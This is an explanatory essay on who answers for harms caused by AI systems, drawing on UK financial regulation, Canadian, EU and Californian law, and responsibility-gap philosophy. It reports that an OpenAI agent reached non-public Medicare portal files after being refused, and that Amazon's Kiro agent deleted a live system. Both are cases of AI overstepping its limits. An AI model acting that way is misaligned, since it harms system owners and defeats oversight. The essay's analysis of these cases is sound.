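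Firms do not have to create a senior post for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that both regulators told Parliament's Treasury Committee they saw no need for one, which in many firms leaves attention on the chief operations officer. This makes sense where AI is one tool among many, but the person who runs the technology may not have chosen to use it on customers.

A 2024 survey suggests that firms had not settled who answers for their use of AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84 per cent of firms had someone accountable for their AI framework, but most firms listed three or more accountable people or bodies. This may be sensible if each has a different job, but if their jobs overlap, a regulator still has to work out which of them should have acted.

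The regime may become lighter. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that a bill before the House of Lords would remove some of the regime's more prescriptive requirements from the governing Act.

### What the FCA expects of firms that use AI

For several years the FCA has said that its existing rules cover AI. Firms have accepted this in principle but struggled to apply it. According to the software vendor Aveni, a Treasury Committee report of January 2026 quoted the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals were "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI. The committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expected from senior managers.

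The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services. His review, published in July 2026, made seven recommendations, which include monitoring the move to autonomous models and adapting the regulatory framework, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain. The review left the senior managers regime unchanged, although A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* anticipated further clarification for autonomous AI. The FCA is taking up six of the recommendations in its current work.

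On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA's collection covers tools that firms buy as well as those they build. It also covers tools that only support a staff member's decision, so its expectations still apply to a bank when an employee makes the final decision.

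The governance findings show that some firms introduced AI tools before deciding who would oversee them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and governance that firms added later left gaps in accountability, according to the National Law Review. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left them with poor records. Some accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them.

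One of the better examples is a firm that set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. The FCA also warns that human review can give false comfort. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) describes the FCA's concern that firms rely too heavily on manual checks while problems in the model or its governance remain. This is close to Green's criticism, but the FCA does not go as far, because it does not require firms to prove before launch that their reviewers are effective.

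The publication probably does not answer the Treasury Committee. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Examples can show a manager that she should challenge a supplier, but they do not show how much testing is enough. The FCA might reply that no fixed amount would suit both a small broker's chatbot and a large bank's lending model.

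AI agents make it harder to allocate responsibility because a customer may bring their own. On 30 October 2026 the FCA and the regulators for competition, data protection and communications published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which shop, pay or deal with businesses on a user's behalf. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that businesses should consider how a customer gives an agent permission, who is responsible if something goes wrong and how the customer can put it right.

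The FCA was firmer about regulated firms in guidance it published in November. It stated that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whoever supplied the system, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that a customer's agent instructs. The institutional view fits this case less well because the bank did not choose the customer's agent. The argument from control supports holding the bank to account for accepting the payment, but not for everything the agent did beforehand.

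### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government focuses more on approval before a system runs. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and has since been amended by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees government administration. The directive makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for meeting its requirements.

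That official's department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects. The answers produce a score, which places the system in one of four levels. Under the scheme as it took effect, the levels determined who had to approve the system and whether a person had to make the final decision:

| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Human involvement | Approval to operate |
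|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | Moderate impact, probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | High impact, ongoing and difficult to reverse | People intervene at specified points and make the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | People intervene at specified points and make the final decision | Treasury Board |

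If a Canadian department ran the benefits office's system, the requirements would depend largely on how the department classified the impact of a false demand for money. At Level II, the notices could go out automatically. If the department recognised that a deduction might cost someone her home, the system could be classified at Level III, where the head of the department would have to approve it and a caseworker would have to decide each case.

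The Directive applies to systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Adding a caseworker who approves everything would therefore not exempt a system from the Directive, though it might exempt one from Article 22 of the GDPR. But the Directive still relies on a human decision at the higher levels, and a caseworker with 96 seconds could formally provide one.

Departments also score their own systems. Strong safeguards can reduce the score, which encourages departments to adopt them but also gives officials some reason to overstate weak ones. Publishing the assessment helps if someone outside the department reads it and can challenge the answers.

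### Rejecting the defence that the system did it

An institution can't be held accountable if it can blame the harm on its software. Air Canada tried something like this in a dispute over a bereavement fare. In 2022 its website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But another page on the website stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim.

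In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

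The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerns liability, so Moffatt received money without any named executive having to explain why the airline gave customers an unreliable chatbot. That may satisfy an ordinary customer with a small loss.

California has put a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, a lender whose AI agent wrongly closed an account could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

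Under AB 316, claimants still have to prove their case, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The lender could therefore argue that it had no way to foresee what the agent would do, which would bring back part of the autonomy argument. It could also blame the developer, and the law does not specify how a court should divide responsibility among a developer that trained the model, a firm that modified it and a deployer that used it.

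### Paperwork, fines and ignorance

A duty to take reasonable steps can reward paperwork. A cautious manager may commission a risk assessment, keep minutes of a discussion and collect a certificate from the supplier. These will look good in an investigation, even if customers continue to receive false demands. If every firm keeps similar records, a regulator may struggle to argue that a reasonable manager would have done more.

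Defenders of the regime can point to the Abarca case, in which the PRA did not regard a supplier's assurances as enough. A regulator can also require the manager to show how many planted errors her reviewers caught, how often customers won their appeals and what she changed afterwards. Firms can still choose flattering measures, but a false demand that a customer has successfully challenged is harder to explain away than an incomplete risk register. Records remain useful because nobody can check what a manager knew without them.

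Fines work badly against public bodies. If a regulator fined the benefits office, taxpayers would bear the cost, including the woman who had received the false demand, and the office might have less to spend on caseworkers. John Edwards, as UK Information Commissioner, gave a similar reason in 2022 for fining public bodies less often. After an NHS trust exposed patients' email addresses, he reduced its proposed fine from £784,800 to £78,400.

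This is a good objection to fines but a weaker one to institutional accountability in general. Compensation also comes from public funds, but it goes to the person who suffered the harm. A court or regulator can order an agency to stop using a system, which takes away the savings that made it attractive. Parliament can question the agency head, and her employer can discipline her. These consequences require someone to remain identifiable after a reorganisation or a change of job, which is a practical reason to adopt the British statement of responsibilities for public bodies.

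A harder objection to answer is that a senior manager may understand the matching rule no better than the caseworker does, and naming her does not make her able to assess it. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports complaints that holding managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand is unduly burdensome. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand the systems in their area, but does not expect them to become technical specialists.

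That answer is persuasive for most systems, because answering for a whole system requires different knowledge from answering for a single case. The agency head needs to know how often the decisions are wrong, which claimants the errors hurt most, whether reviewers catch them and who can stop the system. She does not need to reconstruct all 6,000 decisions made each day. Unlike the caseworker, she can order a test, hire an expert or refuse to buy the product. If she remains ignorant because she never asked, her ignorance does not excuse her on Thompson's account.

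Making a named senior manager answer for a system works less well when the system changes faster than she can learn about it. In a January 2026 speech quoted by Aveni, Mills asked what reasonable steps would look like for a model that "updates weekly". A manager could require notice of each update and test the system again before using it, but a supplier with many customers may refuse to wait for her. She could then switch the system off if her organisation can do the work without it, but she cannot correct a fault in a model that another company built and continues to change.

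## The view that the developer must answer

The case for developer accountability starts with the developer's ability to correct the system it built. Suppose the supplier of the benefits office's matching system sells the same product to 40 agencies of the same size. If corrected payroll entries cause each agency to send 120 false demands a day, the fault produces 4,800 a day in total. The supplier could stop them all by changing one rule, while the 40 agency heads would each have to discover the problem, devise a workaround and train their caseworkers to use it.

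The supplier is also well placed to find the fault first. An agency sees only the complaints it receives and may attribute them to bad luck. The supplier has its own test results and support requests from all 40 customers, and its engineers know which kinds of payroll record they never tested.

There is also an economic reason to make the supplier pay compensation. If it bears none of the cost, it has little reason to pay for tests that protect claimants it will never meet. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The supplier can also spread the cost of compensation across its customers or insure against it, and an insurer would charge more if the supplier tested its rules badly.

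The argument needs some adjustment for models that learn from data. Their developers did not write the rules and often can't explain a particular error. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from banks and insurers said that tracing how inputs lead to outputs was no longer a good way to validate complex models. They wanted more testing and monitoring of results instead. A deployer can do some of that itself, but usually only the developer can compare failures across customers and retrain the model.

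### What buyers can see

British finance offers some evidence of how much deployers depend on their suppliers. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England ran with the FCA and published on 26 October, had 196 respondents, but most of its detailed findings come from the 105 that answered in full. Third-party systems made up 39 per cent of the AI systems they reported and 53 per cent of those they rated highly material, which roughly means those whose failure would matter most.

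The Bank and the FCA also found that 81 per cent relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for highly material third-party systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 77 per cent relied on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house, but only 24 per cent did so for systems they bought. Firms can also lose what understanding they have when a supplier changes the product. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this industry group said they had little control over suppliers' updates, which often came at short notice.

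These figures describe only the firms that took part. Whittaker (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, notes that the survey was voluntary, so firms with little interest in AI may have ignored it. Ten respondents accounted for 62 per cent of the highly material systems, so the 53 per cent figure may reflect a few large firms more than a typical one. Comparisons with the 2024 survey are also risky because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed.

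The survey results support the claim that many deployers know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. The survey cannot show how often a supplier's assurances were false, or how much more a firm could have learned by testing the product itself. A firm that relies on assurances may also run its own tests. The results also do not settle who should answer when a system fails.

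British regulators draw the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, updated its guidance on AI agents in October 2026. Like the FCA, it tells businesses that they remain responsible for what an agent does, even if a third party supplies it. On this view, a bank that can't inspect a product should test it on its own cases or refuse to buy it.

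A bank that refuses one supplier's terms may gain little, because the next supplier may offer much the same terms. Of the relationships that firms reported with suppliers of access to AI models, 54 per cent were with the three largest suppliers.

### Software as a defective product

In the EU, an injured person will be able to claim directly against the developer of defective software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

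Suppose a hospital buys AI software that recommends drug doses. After an update, the software misreads some children's weights, and a child receives a harmful dose.

The software is a product under the new EU Product Liability Directive. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered, so the program is covered whether the hospital installed it or used it over the internet. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

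The family must then show a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's instructions, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and how any ability to keep learning affects its safety. A developer that still controls the software through updates can't defend itself by showing that the first version wasn't defective.

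The family probably has no access to the test records, which was OQ's difficulty with her credit score. If they present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes three situations in which a court must presume that the product was defective:

- The developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.
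- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that exists to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. It may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Developers of new kinds of model will probably rely on this defence often, although member states can restrict it.

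The Directive would be much less useful to the woman with the false benefits notice. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A false debt is a purely financial loss. She might have a claim if the demand made her ill, but not if she only lost £900 and several days on the telephone. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count as damage under the Directive either.

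### What was lost with the AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have helped with some of these losses. It would have covered fault-based claims against deployers as well as developers for any kind of damage that national law compensates. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

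A plumber might lose a loan, and then a contract, because of a faulty AI credit score. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the lender or the developer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, even before he sued. If he then proved that one of them had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the faulty score, so he would not have had to reconstruct what happened inside the model.

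He now depends on national rules about evidence and causation, which differ between member states. It is easy to exaggerate what he lost, because under the proposal he would still have had to prove fault, and the defendant could have rebutted the presumption. The proposal also did not create a right to compensation for financial loss where national law had none. But it would have helped him get evidence, which people in his position often lack, and it would have applied to the deployer too. The Product Liability Directive applies to a deployer mainly when the deployer substantially modifies the product.

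### Developer and deployer under the AI Act

The EU AI Act divides the work of preventing harm between the developer and the institution that uses the system. For a high-risk system, most of the duties before launch fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider. It must assess the risks, manage the quality of its data, document the design, write usable instructions and make sure the system keeps logs. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. After launch, it must monitor how the system performs, correct faults and report serious incidents.

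Besides choosing competent overseers, the deployer must follow the instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. If it sees a risk, it must tell the developer and stop using the system. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system.

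This follows the argument from control fairly closely. If the benefits office's matching system fell under the Act, the supplier would have to test how the system handled corrected payroll entries, and the office would have to notice when claimants kept winning appeals about those entries, though neither duty applies yet.

A deployer takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an office that used a general-purpose chatbot to decide benefit claims would take on these duties by changing the chatbot's purpose. It would then have to assess and document the risks of a system whose inner workings it may never have seen.

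The original developer must normally provide information and technical access. But it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the office with the developer's duties but not the developer's documentation. This is reasonable if the office ignored a real warning, but less so if the developer puts the same sentence in every contract while its sales staff try to sell the system to benefits agencies.

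### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI both built and ran the AI agent involved in an incident on 18 June 2026, so it could not answer complaints as developers often do, by pointing out that the customer chose how to use the product. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. While researching public spending on medicines in Australia for an internal test, it reached non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that gives researchers aggregate figures about Australia's public health insurance.

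The portal had refused the agent some of what it was looking for. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Accounts differ on whether it obtained credentials, such as passwords. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of this, but Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among what the model retrieved.

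OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident only in August, when it searched billions of earlier training and evaluation runs because its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing a mailbox for security tips from the public.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Staff at Services Australia saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

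Albanese made the incident public in late September and set up a taskforce to review how the government handles such incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, helped with a forensic investigation. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the taskforce would also consider whether anyone had committed an offence, and that ministers had not ruled out a referral to the police. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that by 29 September OpenAI had apologised and announced its own Australian taskforce.

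On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the incident might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Kwon promised immediate notification in future and more monitoring during training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

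The test of authority and capacity gives a different answer at each stage:

| Period in 2026 | Who had authority | Who had capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June, while the agent was running | OpenAI over the agent; Services Australia over the portal | Neither had noticed the access |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI, which could notify the agency | OpenAI, which had documented the incident |
| 10 to 15 September | Services Australia, which could repair or close the portal | Services Australia, increasingly, as its staff read and checked the email |
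| From late September | The government, which could investigate and propose new laws | The government, with OpenAI's technical information and its own forensic findings |

On the day of the incident, nobody who could have stopped the agent knew what it was doing. That does little to excuse OpenAI, which had chosen to run an agent with fewer safeguards than its public products and kept records that would have revealed the problem. The delay from 12 August is even harder to defend, because OpenAI knew about the incident for four weeks and could have reported it with one email. Services Australia must answer for handling the message slowly, but not for the weeks before it arrived.

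Existing criminal law fits the incident badly. The closest offence in Australia's Criminal Code requires a person to intentionally cause access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not intend this. A company can sometimes be guilty because its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but a prosecutor would also have to persuade a court to treat the software's actions as the company's own. The delay isn't obviously an offence either, since OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival developer, both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion.

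On 10 November the government accepted all the recommendations of its rapid review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to make reporting mandatory and create an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, with a bill due in 2027. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that the government will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence, and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for this incident. A committee has questioned the company and criticised it in public, but the third part of Bovens's definition, that the actor may face consequences, remains weak.

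Australia already makes it an offence for a company to fail to prevent foreign bribery, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures. A similar offence for AI would let a court examine OpenAI's precautions without looking for an employee who intended the access. Edison points out that the government has not yet decided how much knowledge or negligence to require. If the standard is vague, developers may produce the same defensive paperwork that Britain's senior managers regime can encourage.

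The case strongly supports holding a developer to account for agents it runs itself. The support is weaker when a customer runs the agent, because the customer would have chosen the task and might have switched off a safeguard. Even then, the developer might be the only party able to tell whether its model had behaved the same way elsewhere.

### Unforeseen uses and contract terms

A company that sells a general-purpose model can't foresee everything its customers will do with it. Customers might use the same model to draft wedding speeches and to assess benefit claimants' hardship. The developer has probably never read the benefit rules, and expecting it to test the model against every country's version of them would be unfair.

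But developers can answer for faults that affect many uses without foreseeing each use. If a model often misreads figures in scanned tables, the developer should find that out, whether the tables contain wages or blood pressures. The Product Liability Directive sets a similar limit by referring to reasonably foreseeable use. A developer also learns more after release, so it cannot claim ignorance of a common use indefinitely. This reply is weaker where a customer's contract, such as a hospital's or a bank's, stops the developer from seeing how the model is used.

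Contracts can leave the customer with most of the cost even when the developer was plainly at fault. Suppose the matching system costs the benefits office £200,000 a year and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If refunds and appeals cost the office £3 million, it can recover only £200,000 of that. The supplier might also require the office to cover any claims that members of the public bring against the supplier. A supplier with such a contract may pay for insurance or a few test engineers and see little reason to spend more.

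One answer is that a contract should not bind someone who never signed it. The Product Liability Directive takes this approach and bars developers from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. Between the supplier and the office, a limit can be fair if the office paid a lower price in return and controls how its staff use the system. According to Lewis Silkin, financial firms increasingly negotiate over liability, audit rights and changes to models. A small agency is unlikely to win such terms alone, but the 40 agencies that buy the same system could negotiate together.

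Deployers might become careless if developers paid for everything. The supplier did not decide that caseworkers would have 96 seconds per notice, and it could not stop the office from sending 6,000 notices a day. Under a fair division, the supplier would answer for the matching rule and any warning it failed to pass on, while the office would answer for the volume, the staffing and its response to complaints. The woman with the false notice should not have to work out which of them was at fault. She could claim from the office, which could then recover the supplier's share if its contract allowed it.

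Insurance is only a partial solution. Insurers can cope with many small losses if they occur independently, but a fault in a widely used model can harm the customers of hundreds of deployers on the same day. Cover for such losses may be expensive or have a low limit, and a small developer could go bankrupt before paying everyone.

The division between supplier and office also assumes that someone can trace the harm to one side or the other. An update might work at 39 offices and fail at the fortieth because of an old payroll format that the office had forgotten and the supplier had never seen. Each could have tested its own part properly and still missed the fault.

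## The dispute over whether anyone can answer at all

If the supplier and the fortieth office both tested their parts properly, it seems unfair to blame either for the false notices. Such cases are difficult for the three views described so far, which all assume that some person or organisation can fairly answer for what a system does. Some philosophers think these cases will become common as more systems learn from experience.

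### The argument from control

The programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this argument its best-known form in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The paper starts from the idea that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who had that control. It describes what the machine will do in normal use, and the operator accepts responsibility by switching it on. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

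Matthias argues that for a growing class of machine actions nobody has enough control to take responsibility, and he calls this the responsibility gap. It arises with machines that keep learning, because no manual can reliably describe how they will behave. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but it can't predict what a particular lift will do at a particular time. The system learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias doesn't expect society to give up such machines, because fixed programs can't handle tasks like traffic control or medical diagnosis. He wants morality and the law to find a way to deal with the gap.

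The notice to the woman with the corrected payroll entry falls outside it because the supplier's engineers wrote the matching rule themselves, and Matthias accepts that programmers answer for errors in such programs.

But suppose the supplier replaces the rule with a model that keeps learning from its results and counts a notice as a success when the claimant pays. After six months the model has learned that people who have recently moved house usually pay without appealing, so it sends them more notices, although many owe nothing. Nobody at the supplier or the office wrote that rule or knows that the model is using it.

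Matthias's argument is stronger for each of these notices than for the system as a whole. No one could have predicted that the model would pick a particular claimant. But the supplier chose payment as the measure of success, and a tester could have asked what kind of person pays a debt she doesn't owe. Matthias considers the reply that designers can at least predict a machine's behaviour statistically, but rejects it because a statistic can't guarantee against an error in a given case. He is right about individual cases, but the agency head must answer for the system's error rate, which she can measure without predicting any single notice.

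The argument is also weaker for legal liability, which Matthias mostly treats together with moral responsibility, because strict liability does not require fault.

### Decisions that no machine should make

The philosopher Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion in a 2007 article on autonomous weapons. According to Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Sparrow argued that armies should not use weapons for which nobody can be responsible, because doing so would violate the principles of just war.

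A similar rule for office work appears on a slide reportedly from a 1979 IBM training course. Nobody can hold a computer accountable, according to the slide, so a computer must never make a management decision. The premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion also assumes that only whoever makes a decision can answer for it. Ordinary practice contradicts this assumption. A bank, for example, answers for a cash machine that wrongly refuses a withdrawal. If the benefits office followed the rule literally, it could not send even its automatic notices for less than £200, although the head of debt recovery answers for those as a group.

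A narrower rule, limited to grave harms that nobody can undo, is easier to defend. The office can refund £150 and apologise. If it stops all of a family's payments, they may lose their home before anyone hears their appeal. The office could reserve that decision for a person and still let the system settle small debts.

### Whether there is a gap

Peter Königs accepts that autonomous systems may create responsibility gaps but thinks "we need not be too concerned about them" (quoted by his critic Champagne (2025) in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*). He argues that an engineer or operator whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm is still to blame, however autonomous the system is. In his view, a gap can arise only where everyone took proper care, so people still have a reason to be careful.

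The supplier rewarded its model for payments without checking who was paying. That was probably careless, so Königs could find someone to blame. If the supplier had checked and the pattern had appeared only later, he could accept that nobody was to blame for the first notices. But once people who had moved house began to complain, ignoring their complaints would be negligent.

Champagne objects that a gap in responsibility is a problem by definition, just as a calamity has to bother someone to be a calamity. On this view, holding people responsible is good, so being unable to do so must be bad. The objection does little to weaken Königs's position, because a gap can be bad in principle and still be too small or rare to justify much concern.

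Champagne's other objection is that nobody can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous robot will do, so asking engineers to take more care is useless. This objection depends on a very strong sense of autonomy, close to free will, and Champagne says that nobody has yet built a robot that can make its own decisions. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, explain how easily people confuse this strong sense with a weaker one. Engineers call a system autonomous if it can work without a prompt at each step. Philosophers who follow Kant mean the ability to adopt moral principles for oneself, which no current AI system has.

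Their example is Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, which had the task of fixing a fault in a cost-reporting service in December 2025. According to the reports they cite, Kiro instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. People had given the agent permission to delete a live system, and Amazon had not extended its two-person approval rule to agents' actions. Those decisions were open to question even if nobody could have predicted or explained the agent's choice.

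Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher summarises the argument this way: if the harm can be traced to people, they are responsible and there is no gap; if it can't, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame, then the demand for a culprit was mistaken and there is still no gap.

This works better for blame than for other things a claimant might want. A woman who receives a false notice after moving house may not care whether anyone deserves resentment. She wants the office to withdraw the notice and explain why it picked her, and somebody has to do that even if nobody was at fault. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon suggest that the whole debate repeats older arguments about what responsibility is, especially how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. That would explain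 why writers who agree about the facts of a case can still disagree about whether it contains a responsibility gap.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, deal with this by separating four kinds of responsibility. Here is how each could go missing in the benefits office, with a remedy that follows their approach:

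| Gap | What is missing | Example in the benefits office | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, but nobody foresaw the pattern among people who had moved | Tell managers the model's limits before launch, so that anyone who ignores them does so knowingly |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to others | A caseworker cannot say why she approved a notice | Teach caseworkers how the model works and what their approval is for |
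| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to a forum | The supplier won't show auditors how the model works | Write access for the office and its auditors into the contract |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Engineers measure only how much money comes in | Give engineers the duty, training and time to test for false demands |

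Their scheme covers systems that Matthias's argument leaves out, because some of these gaps can occur without machine learning. The original matching rule left no gap in culpability, since its engineers wrote it and could have tested it. But it would have left a gap in public accountability if the supplier had refused to disclose it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on American welfare systems, in which private contractors could not or would not explain their software's failures.

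The remedies also differ. Software that explains its outputs might help the caseworker talk to a claimant, but the explanation may arrive only after the harm, and it does not oblige anyone to act on it. An explanation is also not always necessary for blame. A manager who knows a model is unpredictable and uses it anyway can fairly take the blame for the result, even if no one ever works out why the model went wrong.

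Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued that gaps in culpability are nothing new. Bridges sometimes collapse through nobody's fault, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk as low as was technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. They also worry that engineers would set the standard by which others judge them. The supplier's engineers might honestly believe that 3 per cent is the lowest achievable error rate, but claimants could reasonably answer that the office should then send fewer notices.

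They propose designing the whole organisation around the tracking and tracing conditions, so that somebody has the knowledge and motivation to answer in each of the four ways. They leave much of the detail to later work. Distinguishing the four gaps is useful even without that solution, because an office can check for each one separately.

### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher thinks philosophers have been too quick to assume that every responsibility gap needs filling. Some choices are tragic in his sense, meaning that two moral obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other, so whoever chooses must fail one. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients faces such a choice. People often punish the doctor for it anyway, or she punishes herself. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but this relieves the doctor only if people accept that nobody is responsible for which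 patient it chose.

He attaches several conditions. The choice must really be tragic, the system must be reliable and take account of the competing values, and people must keep enough hard decisions for themselves to remain capable of making them.

The false notices don't meet the first condition, because whether a claimant owes money is a question of fact with a right answer. The office might face a tragic choice elsewhere. Suppose it can afford to cancel 50 debts this month, but 80 families are in equally desperate need. It would be cruel to make a caseworker choose and then blame her for the 30 families left out. A lottery might make the choice just as well as an AI system. Danaher accepts this when the claims are evenly balanced, but when they are not, he prefers a system that can weigh reasons.

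The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for it. Hospital managers would have to answer for how they divided their budget, and he sees no reason to excuse them because they let a machine divide it. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the outcome is painful, as when two parties sensibly take a dispute to an arbitrator. He also questions whether anyone should have been blamed for tragic choices before machines were involved.

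Danaher has the stronger argument about the 30 families, but the gap he defends is small because someone still has to answer for using the system, for the values it applies and for funding 50 cancellations instead of 80.

An agency could also use tragedy as an excuse. Danaher discusses what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering, in which an organisation hides its own part in an outcome behind a machine. Rubel and colleagues accuse Facebook of doing this when it blamed the complexity of its advertising system for antisemitic targeting categories, although it controlled the system and profited from it. Danaher would require an open discussion of whether a choice is really tragic before it is delegated. The benefits office should not pass that test by arguing that twenty caseworkers can't check 6,000 notices, because the office decided how many to send.

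### Payment without a culprit

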